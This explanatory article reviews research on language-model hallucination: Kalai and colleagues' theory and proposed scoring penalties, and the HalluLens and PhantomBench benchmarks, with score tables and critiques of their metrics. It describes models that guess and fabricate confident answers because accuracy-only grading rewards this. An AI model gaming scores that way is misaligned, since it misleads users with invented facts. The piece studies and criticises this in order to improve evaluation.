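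Kalai and colleagues prove that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, must make errors in some cases. One example uses the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". The two words before "her" or "his" are "out of" in both, so a trigram model must make the same prediction for both. If the sentences are equally common, it will choose the wrong pronoun at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

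The explanation for references is less convincing because it has no comparable proof or test. "Poor model" could account for nearly any error that the singleton rate does not predict. To support the explanation, someone would have to show that models misremember references more often than other facts that appear equally often in training.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this thoroughly, because the best-known benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that picks a random date for each of 1,000 unknown birthdays will get two or three right on average and outscore a model that abstains.

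They examined ten benchmarks to find out how common this grading is. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a test of programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

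Ranking models by accuracy can also favor the one that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the apparent value of a fix. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers, kept the first if they were consistent, and abstained otherwise. This cut errors in all four models, but it also cut accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.28 if each wrong answer had lost a point.

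### The penalty for a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability q of being right can expect to score q − (1 − q)L if it answers. This is above zero when q/(1 − q) is greater than L. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, the tester therefore sets the penalty at

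L = t/(1 − t).

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Other thresholds lead to different choices:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
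|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy scoring, where answering always has a higher expected score than abstaining. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would favor answering at any confidence above two thirds. The *Nature* version gives the correct figure, 3. It also describes an equivalent scheme that may be easier to explain to a test-taker: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and t points for abstaining. At t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, because abstaining earns 0.75 points and answering earns 0.6 on average.

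India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted points for wrong answers, as some hallucination benchmarks already do. Kalai and colleagues would also state the penalty in the instructions, because how cautious a model should be depends on how large the penalty is. They want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the scheme, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test that few leaderboards include.

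With the scoring rule stated in the SimpleQA questions, the consistency check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. Abstaining made no sense at zero penalty, so the gain there came from a different technique, picking the better of the two answers. The models responded only partly to the instructions. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than never answering.

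Users, however, rarely state a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary benchmarks, which don't state one either, are more realistic in this respect. A model might learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties but go on guessing in normal conversation. Their experiment did not test for this. The scheme also has only three outcomes, so it doesn't account for hedged replies such as "probably sometime in the autumn" or distinguish small mistakes from large ones.

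### What follows for chatbots

The pretraining theorem applies to calibrated base models, but people mostly use post-trained ones. The GPT-4 plots suggest that post-training can destroy the calibration the theorem requires. A singleton rate of 20% therefore does not mean that a chatbot will get 20% of birthday questions wrong. Post-training might lower the error rate by teaching the model to abstain, or raise it by teaching the model to answer questions that a base model would not have answered.

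The grading argument applies to chatbots more directly, but it does not prove that developers' pursuit of high scores makes chatbots guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy for getting the highest score on a test marked 1 or 0. They point out that Google and OpenAI report results on these benchmarks when they release models, and argue that scores influence the choice of data, architecture and training method throughout development. This is plausible, but a direct test would compare models that developers had selected under different scoring rules, and the *Nature* experiment only rescored existing ones. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper for the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the work "entirely theoretical".

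The singleton bound also does not cover invented names like those in HalluLens. It concerns real people, with real birthdays, who could have appeared in the training text but did not. True text would not describe the invented bookshop Storyhouse, so questions about it do not count toward the error rate that the theorem bounds. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as a separate cause of error but give no theorem for them. The two cases are still indirectly connected, because if a model cannot distinguish an invented bookshop from a real one that it never read about, whatever leads it to describe the real one will probably lead it to describe the invented one too.

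A model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to guess it, and Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucination. But scoring by accuracy still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

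In the same summary, OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the theorem because the system is badly calibrated as a model of language.

Such a system would be of little use as a chatbot, and other theoretical work suggests that this limitation is hard to avoid. Kalai and colleagues cite results by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but it then leaves unanswered some questions it might have got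 right.

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use a quite different kind of mathematics to defend the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their simplest proof is a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some class that a computer could enumerate, along with all possible inputs. They then define the correct answer to input 1 as one that differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to input 2 as one that differs from model 2's, and so on down the list. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. More training does not help, because the list can include every model at every stage of its training.

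The proof is valid, but it has little to do with the fabrications users encounter. It defines the correct answers to disagree with the models, without reference to facts about the world. It guarantees only that each model makes at least one error among infinitely many inputs, whereas the singleton bound gives an error rate and identifies the kind of fact involved. The proof also counts abstention as an error. If model 2 answers "I don't know" to input 2, the proof defines some other answer as correct.

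Mohsin and colleagues' other main example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Each case has a correct answer, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can find it for every program. Suppose a model answered "stops" or "runs forever" for every program and made only finitely many mistakes. A programmer could list those mistakes in a table with the right answers, and consult the table before asking the model. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes. This argument assumes that the model never abstains. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could decline to answer, but write that doing so "reveals incompleteness". Kalai and colleagues would count that reply as valid.

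The practical importance of the halting result is also uncertain. Mohsin and colleagues note that users do ask whether a loop in their code will terminate. But many such loops are easy to analyse, and the theorem can't be used to estimate how often a model will meet a hard one.

Kalai and colleagues have their own result about problems that are too hard to compute. Suppose a model without the key is trained on encrypted messages, each followed by its correct decryption. If the encryption is secure, the model cannot distinguish right decryptions from wrong ones, so it does badly at Is-It-Valid. A calibrated base model will then give a wrong decryption almost every time. "I don't know" would be a valid reply, but the training text always gives a decryption instead.

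## HalluLens on real subjects: short answers and long texts

Kalai and colleagues' theorem sets a minimum error rate for base models, but measuring how often chatbots fabricate requires testing them. HalluLens combines six tests. Bang and colleagues designed three, in which the model answers from memory, and borrowed three, in which it works from a supplied document. One of the new tests, NonExistentRefusal, contains questions about invented names. The other two cover real subjects that have Wikipedia articles. PreciseWikiQA questions can be answered in a word or phrase, while LongWiki questions need at least a paragraph. Bang and colleagues assume that the models were trained on Wikipedia, so they treat a wrong answer on either test as a failure to reproduce something in the training data.

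HalluLens ran its new tests on 13 chat models: four of Meta's Llama models, two each from Alibaba (Qwen2.5), Google (Gemma 2), Mistral and Anthropic (Claude 3), and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All 13 date from 2024 and newer models have since replaced them, so the scores don't describe current models.

Benchmarks on the public web tend to end up in training data, and a model can then score well by reciting the answers. For its new tests, HalluLens therefore replaces a fixed list of questions with a fresh set for each run, generated mostly with the help of language models. Two laboratories will never use quite the same questions, so their scores are comparable only if different sets give nearly the same result. To check this, Bang and colleagues ran everything three times. On PreciseWikiQA, a model's hallucination rate varied between runs with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point,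 and its other scores varied less.

### Writing 5,000 questions

The questions come from GoodWiki, a public collection of 44,754 Wikipedia articles marked as good quality, copied on 4 September 2023. Models do worse on obscure subjects, so a set that happened to contain more of them would lower every score. Bang and colleagues control for this with *harmonic centrality*, a measure of how easily readers can reach an article by following links. For an article x, it is

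H(x) = sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other articles y,

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. An article one click away adds 1 to the total, an article two clicks away adds 1/2, and an article with no route to x adds nothing. "World War II" scores high, and the article on *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from Madagascar, scores low. Bang and colleagues use the score as a stand-in for how often a subject appears in training data, which they cannot count directly. They sort the articles into ten bins by centrality, draw 500 at random from each, and pick one section at random from each article.

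Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then writes a question about the section, following instructions to make it objective and answerable from the section alone, with a single word or phrase as its only answer. In a separate step, the same model receives the question and the source text and either gives the answer or replies "unanswerable". If it replies "unanswerable", the question-writing step starts again. Separating the steps guards against questions that sound reasonable but that the text doesn't answer. The software also discards questions with answers longer than ten words.

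The questions range from general knowledge, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, to trivia, such as where the film *Honeyland* ranked among the best foreign films of 2019 in an IndieWire survey of more than 300 critics.

Human annotators checked 250 of the question-and-answer pairs against the source text and found 243 of the answers (97.2%) correct. Bang and colleagues report that two others were partly correct and that "0.02%" could not be verified. That must be a slip for 2%, or five answers, which brings the total to 250. If so, none of the reference answers in the sample was plainly wrong. But the annotators looked only at the source text, so they would not have noticed if a question had a second correct answer elsewhere.

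### Three rates that combine

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is also the judge. It labels every reply that does not abstain as correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable replies both count as hallucinations, since every question has an answer. Bang and colleagues report that the judge's accuracy is 96.67% for abstention and 95.56% for correctness.

The line between abstaining and answering is sometimes arbitrary. The judge's instructions include a worked example about which team the cyclist Anna van der Breggen joined in 2014. The chatbot denies that she made a pivotal move to a team that year, says it could find no information about one, and asks for more context. The instructions classify this as an attempt to answer because the chatbot disputed the question. Since the premise is true, the reply would count as a hallucination, although much of it reads like an abstention.

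Three metrics follow from the labels:

- **False refusal rate:** abstentions divided by all questions.
- **Hallucination rate when answering:** wrong answers divided by attempted answers.
- **Correct answer rate:** correct answers divided by all questions.

Any two of them determine the third, because a model has to attempt a question and then get it right:

correct answer rate = (1 − false refusal rate) × (1 − hallucination rate when answering).

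GPT-4o abstained on 4.13% of questions and got 45.15% of its attempts wrong, so it answered 52.6% of all questions correctly. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest Llama model, abstained on 56.77% and got 26.84% of its attempts wrong, so it answered 31.6% of all questions correctly. Out of 5,000 questions, GPT-4o gave about 2,630 right answers and 2,160 wrong ones, while Llama gave about 1,580 right answers and 580 wrong ones.

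Bang and colleagues do not list wrong answers as a share of all questions, but subtracting the percentages of abstentions and correct answers from 100% gives that share. The table is sorted by it, lowest first, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong, of attempts | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.09 | 48.37 | 8.73 | 8.18 |
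| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.77 | 26.84 | 31.62 | 11.61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.03 | 37.30 | 30.08 | 17.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.64 | 51.30 | 17.71 | 18.65 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.68 | 56.24 | 18.96 | 24.36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.01 | 50.19 | 39.84 | 40.15 |
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 45.15 | 52.59 | 43.28 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 19.23 | 68.29 | 25.61 | 55.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.89 | 76.01 | 18.50 | 58.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.93 | 78.08 | 18.43 | 65.64 |
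| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.85 | 85.22 | 12.73 | 73.42 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.05 | 75.50 | 24.24 | 74.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.77 | 81.19 | 17.34 | 74.89 |

A different model ranks first on each metric. GPT-4o gives the most correct answers, Llama-3.1-405B has the lowest error rate when it answers, and Llama-3.1-8B gives the fewest wrong answers overall. Llama-3.1-8B also gives the fewest correct answers, because it attempts only about one question in six. GPT-4o ranks seventh by total wrong answers.

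The best model therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points. GPT-4o scores higher than Llama-3.1-405B until L reaches about 0.66, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 40%. Above that, Llama scores higher. When L is 1, Llama scores 20 points per hundred questions and GPT-4o scores 9.

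The hallucination rate when answering can also be misleading, because it covers a different set of questions for each model. Bang and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as less prone to hallucination than Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, because Llama got 48% of its attempts wrong and Qwen got 85% wrong. But Llama attempted about 850 questions and Qwen about 4,300. The Llama models abstained more often on obscure subjects, so the questions Llama attempted were probably easier. Qwen also gave more right answers in total. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models attempted.

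In the scores by difficulty bin, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet got more of their attempts wrong as the subjects became more obscure, while Llama-3.1-405B's error rate stayed about the same. This is roughly what one would expect if Llama-3.1-405B was abstaining on the questions it was most likely to get wrong. GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo rarely abstained, however obscure the subject.

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B are the same size, but the earlier model abstained on 52% of questions and the later one on only 20%. The later model's share of right answers was about 10 percentage points higher, but its share of wrong answers was about 22 points higher. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would show this as a clear improvement. Kalai and colleagues criticize this kind of scoring because it rewards guessing.

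Within a family, the larger model usually made fewer errors when it answered, although Claude 3 Sonnet made more than the smaller Haiku. Bang and colleagues also write that larger models tend to abstain less than smaller ones in the same family, but their numbers support this less well, because Llama-3.1-405B abstained more than Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-14B abstained more than Qwen2.5-7B.

These scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding how far to trust one of them. The ten bins count equally, so the rodent from Madagascar counts as much as World War II, though people presumably ask about the war far more often. The scores therefore don't measure the chance that a model answers an ordinary question wrongly.

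The test is still hard for smaller and open models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is a technical report on a Swiss family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both models attempted more than eight in ten PreciseWikiQA questions and got six or seven in ten of all questions wrong. These error rates are comparable to the last column of the table and fall within the range of the Gemma and Qwen models of 2024. The developers write that they have not found a way yet to reduce these errors without making the models decline too many harmless requests.

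*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) uses HalluLens to compare ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which produce a whole passage at once and refine it over many steps. The developers of Dream-7B, a diffusion model, built it from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, so the two start from much the same knowledge. Dream got 92.5% of its attempts wrong and Qwen 89.1%. The gap was wider between LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model, at 95.1% and Llama-3-8B at 85.9%, but those two do not share weights, so the gap may come from differences in their knowledge. All four are pretrained models without chat training, which partly explains their high error rates.

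### Grading a long answer claim by claim

A typical LongWiki question is about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. The reply may contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong, so a single verdict on the whole text would not be very informative. LongWiki builds on three earlier methods for grading such texts. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into small claims and checks each one. It was limited to biographies and measured only *precision*, the share of claims that the evidence supports, so a very short, cautious biography could get a perfect score. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks the claims by searching the web and also gives credit for the number of supported claims. VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims.

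Bang and colleagues adopt most of this approach but search only Wikipedia, because a web search would return information about events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

For long texts, HalluLens generates 250 questions in much the same way as for PreciseWikiQA, with 50 from each of the five easier bins. Models would decline to answer so many questions from the harder bins that little would be left to grade. HalluLens discards a question if a sample answer has fewer than four sentences. In a check of 100 questions, all made sense on their own and could be answered from the source text, and 97 needed a paragraph-long answer.

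Grading a reply takes four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct decides whether the reply abstains.
2. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct splits the remaining replies into claims. For example, it divides a sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan into three: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, it has a white background, and it is square.
3. The software collects the article that the question came from and any article with a name from the question in its title. It cuts them into passages of 256 tokens and selects the five that best match the claim.
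4. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct decides whether those passages support the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if they contradict it or simply don't mention it.

If a reply contains n claims and the passages support S of them, its scores are

precision = S/n

recall at K = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, and Bang and colleagues set it to 32. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training models to write accurate long answers, defines F1 the same way and sets it to zero for a reply with no supported claims.

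Take a reply with 25 claims, 20 of them supported. Its precision is 20/25 = 0.80, its recall is 20/32 = 0.625, and its F1 is

2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / (0.80 + 0.625) = 0.70.

Now suppose the model adds 12 more claims, and half of them are supported. The reply now has 26 supported claims out of 37, so precision falls to 0.70 and recall rises to 0.81. F1 rises to 0.75, although the number of unsupported claims has more than doubled, from 5 to 11.

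This happens because, for a reply with no more than 32 supported claims, F1 simplifies to 2S/(n + 32). Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current F1. For the first version of the reply, that threshold is 35%. F1 at 32 thus rewards guessing in long answers, much as accuracy does in short ones, until a reply reaches 32 supported claims. After that, only precision affects the score, so an extra claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the reply's precision so far.

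GPT-4o had the highest F1, 75.80, and Mistral 7B the lowest, 46.08. Llama-3.1-405B was second with 61.98, so GPT-4o's lead was almost as large as the gap between second and last place. These are the scores of six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Abstained | Precision | Recall at 32 | F1 at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 71.03 | 84.89 | 75.80 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 8.93 | 56.94 | 74.44 | 61.98 |
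| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.67 | 65.24 | 58.95 | 58.54 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.93 | 56.97 | 65.03 | 58.50 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.00 | 38.06 | 66.88 | 47.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.13 | 39.45 | 58.03 | 46.08 |

The F1 column is slightly lower than the averages beside it would suggest because Bang and colleagues calculate F1 for each reply and then take the mean. Models with similar F1 scores can also behave differently. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet have nearly the same score, but Haiku's replies contained fewer supported claims and a smaller share of unsupported ones, which makes it the better choice for someone who wants a short and reliable answer.

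Setting K at 32 also affects the results. Bang and colleagues cite SAFE's own scores for GPT-4 Turbo, which had an F1 of 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Neither score is more correct, since K depends on how much detail a reader wants, which presumably varies by subject.

With a fixed K, a true but irrelevant claim also counts as much as a central one. A reply about Cyclone Bejisa could improve its recall by adding facts about Réunion's volcanoes. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) makes a similar criticism of FActScore and SAFE, which score the claims in a reply but not whether it covers what a full answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces K with a list of facts. It retrieves documents about the question, extracts the relevant facts from them, and measures how many of those the reply covers. Facts about volcanoes would no longer raise recall, but the result then depends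 on how good the retrieved documents are.

### Errors in the checking

To test the automatic grading, annotators labeled 500 claims by hand. The final verdicts matched their labels 76.8% of the time, which Bang and colleagues describe as comparable to earlier studies. Still, the two differed on almost one claim in four, much more often than for the short answers.

Some of the errors come from the search. For 15.4% of the claims, the annotators found relevant evidence in Wikipedia that the software had missed. The verdict was correct anyway in 6.8% of cases, such as the claim that human hair is made of keratin, perhaps because the checking model already knew the answer. This is still a flaw, since the checker is supposed to rely on the passages. If both percentages refer to the full 500 claims, missed evidence accounts for 8.6 points of the disagreement, and the other 14.6 points have some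 other cause, such as the checker misreading the passages.

Errors at this rate could distort the scores considerably. If the checker mislabelled supported and unsupported claims equally often, 23.2% of the time, GPT-4o's measured precision of 71% would correspond to a true figure of about 89%, and Mistral Nemo's 38% to about 28%. These corrected figures are only illustrative, because the real errors are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. But random errors of this kind pull all the scores towards 50%, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the scores.

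Precision also depends on which sources the checker uses. Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 92.8% in SAFE's tests, which used web searches, and 65.2% on LongWiki. The questions and the checking models also differed, so the choice of evidence can't explain the whole gap.

### Does the test fit the definition?

HalluLens's definition of hallucination excludes any statement that some part of the training data supports, but PreciseWikiQA does not check for such support. Its judge compares each answer with a single reference taken from one section of one article. One question asks who played flute on "Living in the Material World", a George Harrison song. Suppose a fan site in the training data names the wrong musician and the model repeats it. The definition treats this as a factual error but not a hallucination, while the test counts it as a hallucination. If the model instead names the right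 flautist by luck, with no support in its training data, it has hallucinated by the definition, but the test marks the answer correct.

Lucky guesses are probably rare when the answer is a name or an exact figure. Errors copied from other documents are harder to estimate. Researchers could estimate them roughly by running PreciseWikiQA on a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and searching that data for the model's wrong answers.

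LongWiki has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a reply of several paragraphs may include true details that no Wikipedia article contains. In the hand-labeled sample, 5% of claims could not be verified anywhere in Wikipedia. The test counts these as hallucinations, although the model may have learned some of them from a book or a newspaper. Bang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

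In practice, PreciseWikiQA tests only whether a model can recall facts it had a chance to learn. This restriction is useful because it keeps most outdated answers from counting as hallucinations. But Bang and colleagues report that PreciseWikiQA ranks models much as SimpleQA does. They class SimpleQA as a factuality benchmark, and about 80% of its questions draw on Wikipedia. On this evidence, their distinction between hallucination and factuality makes little difference to which models score well on short questions.

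Calling this the "false refusal rate" also assumes that every abstention is a mistake because the answer was in the training data. But a model does not retain everything it trains on, and Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, can hardly have memorised the details of every Wikipedia article. If it had not retained where *Honeyland* ranked, abstaining was the honest reply, and Bang and colleagues elsewhere recommend abstaining when a model lacks the knowledge to answer. The false refusal rate does not distinguish such abstentions from those where the model had retained the answer but did not give it.

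### What fresh questions prevent

Bang and colleagues call PreciseWikiQA "ungameable" because it has no fixed question set for a model to memorise. Generating new questions for each run protects against accidental leakage. If one run's questions and answers ended up on the web and then in a model's training data, they would help that model very little on the next run. With bins of equal size, two runs would share about 560 of their 5,000 articles, and most of those would yield a different section or question.

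Because the articles and the code that turns them into questions are public, a developer could deliberately train a model on hundreds of thousands of questions in the same style, generated from the same 44,754 articles. The model would improve on GoodWiki subjects but might be no more reliable on others. The usual defence, keeping some articles out of the training data, would defeat the purpose of the test, which needs subjects the model has been trained on. A more practical check would be to draw some questions from the millions of Wikipedia articles outside GoodWiki, matched for centrality, and see whether the model does noticeably worse on them.

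All three runs of PreciseWikiQA also used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to write the questions, supply the reference answers and judge the replies, and it was one of the 13 models under test. Any tendency to write questions that suit Llama models, or to misclassify another family's abstentions, would therefore recur in every run, and the results would still look stable. Guo and Tan used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the questions and judge the replies. Their LongWiki F1 for Qwen2.5-7B was 38.7%, compared with the 53.28% that Bang and colleagues report. However, Guo and Tan tested the pretrained version and Bang and colleagues the chat version, so the gap can't be attributed to the change of judge alone. Regrading the original replies with a judge from another company would show how much of the gap comes from the judge.

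## Questions about things that do not exist

NonExistentRefusal needs no reference answer, unlike the two Wikipedia tests that Bang and colleagues designed for HalluLens. No training text describes an invented shop such as Storyhouse, so any specific description of it is fabricated. The judge only has to decide whether the model answered as if the shop existed. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of questions that the model answered this way, and lower is better.

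Psychologists have long asked people about things that do not exist. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) describes a questionnaire that asks people which terms they recognise and includes a few invented ones. Some people claim to know "choraline", which sounds like chlorine but means nothing. The researchers dropped the questionnaire after a GPT model scored perfectly on it twice. Newer tests use invented names that are much harder to spot.

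### Mixed and generated names

HalluLens uses two sets of names. Software makes one set by swapping words between the names of real species or real medicines and checking that the result is not in the database. The species come from ITIS, a taxonomic database with more than 145,000 records, and the medicines from a list of about 250,000 products. This set has 8,000 names, 2,000 each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. One question is "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." *Penapis* is a real genus of bees and many species names include "lusitanica", which means Portuguese, but the combination is invented.

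Language models made up the other 1,950 names, which are for businesses, events and product brands. Bang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo, with two proposing names and the third combining the proposals. They rotated these roles because a model may recognise its own inventions, and ran a web search for each name to confirm that it doesn't exist. Mistral Nemo did best on names it had made up, although it still accepted 74.62% of them. Llama-3.1-405B did worse on its own names than on those from the other models.

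Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judges whether each reply treats the thing as real. On 440 replies from 11 models, it agreed with human annotators 94.77% of the time. These are the false acceptance rates of the 13 models, all from 2024, in percent:

| Model | Mixed names | Generated names | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.48 | 2.28 | 6.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 6.58 | 13.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.73 | 7.32 | 24.02 |
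| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.12 | 11.16 | 29.64 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.49 | 13.40 | 36.94 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.08 | 10.43 | 39.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.70 | 21.47 | 40.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.86 | 14.77 | 40.82 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 60.97 | 20.94 | 40.95 |
| GPT-4o | 65.89 | 18.74 | 42.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.46 | 34.24 | 49.35 |
| Mistral Nemo | 90.87 | 76.12 | 83.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.74 | 77.98 | 86.36 |

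In the HalluLens paper's table, all 13 models accepted mixed names more often than generated ones, although the paper's text states the opposite. The paper also states that larger models generally do better, but Llama-3.1-8B did better than Llama-3.1-70B on both sets. The models rank fairly similarly on the two sets. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 62 are in the same order on both (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.59).

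Mixed names may be harder because both halves are real and appear in the training data. An unfamiliar Latin name is also unremarkable because there are so many obscure species. GPT-4o accepted 91% of the invented bacteria, 82% of the plants and 68% of the animals, but only 22% of the medicines.

Gemma declines to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so Bang and colleagues checked a sample of its replies and manually assigned both Gemma models a rate of 0.00 for medicines. These refusals are a safety policy and don't show that Gemma recognised the invented names as false. Without the medicines, Gemma-2-27B accepted 81.3% of the mixed names and GPT-4o 80.6%, so Gemma's five-point lead in the table disappears.

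The test also gives the same score to every reply that accepts an invented entity as real, however much the reply makes up. For example, when asked about *Koponeniella brandegeei*, an invented species, a Claude model replied that the plant belongs to the genus *Koponeniella*, is a flowering plant and is native to Mexico, and added that this was all it could state with confidence. The genus can be read from the name, but the Mexican origin is made up.

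### PhantomBench: recombining real terms

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains a much larger set of 62,411 invented names, none of them written by a language model. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are "entities", mostly events such as festivals, elections and battles.

The software makes a fake term by replacing half of the words in a real one with other real words or with blends of two words. For example, it blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It makes a fake entity by combining a phrase that recurs in many real names with a rarer one, so "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" become a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human.

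The software then searches for each name in Dolma, a public collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, code and encyclopedic text. It tries four styles of capitalisation and discards the name if it finds any exact match.

The main questions cover whether the thing exists, what it means, and the date and place associated with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each reply abstains. Jung and Gonen call the share that don't abstain the "hallucination rate", which is in effect a false acceptance rate. On the full benchmark, it ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. These figures are averages that give each of the 17 sources of names equal weight, so 302 terms from one medical source count as much as 28,347 from another.

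Four models appear in both benchmarks, with very different scores:

| Model | HalluLens average | PhantomBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 | 9.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4 | 33.9 |

Differences in judging probably explain part of the gap. Jung and Gonen instruct their judge to count several kinds of reply as abstention, including a request for more context and an answer to a corrected version of the question. A quarter of their questions also ask directly whether the thing exists. A false acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on the names, the questions and the judge, so a model's rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another.

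### What the question takes for granted

"Does the term 'entermolecule chemistry' actually exist?" invites the model to say no. "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?" presupposes that the term exists. Jung and Gonen compared the two forms on a subset of 1,060 invented terms. These are some of the false acceptance rates, in percent:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
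|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.83 | 35.00 | 2.26 | 15.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.74 | 33.21 | 20.85 | 19.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.34 | 26.42 | 0.94 | 3.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.30 | 87.26 | 69.25 | 85.28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning effort) | 4.06 | 54.77 | 55.01 | 72.68 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always said that an invented term did not exist when asked directly, but when asked what the terms meant, it gave meanings for more than a third of them. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when the user's question assumes that the thing exists.

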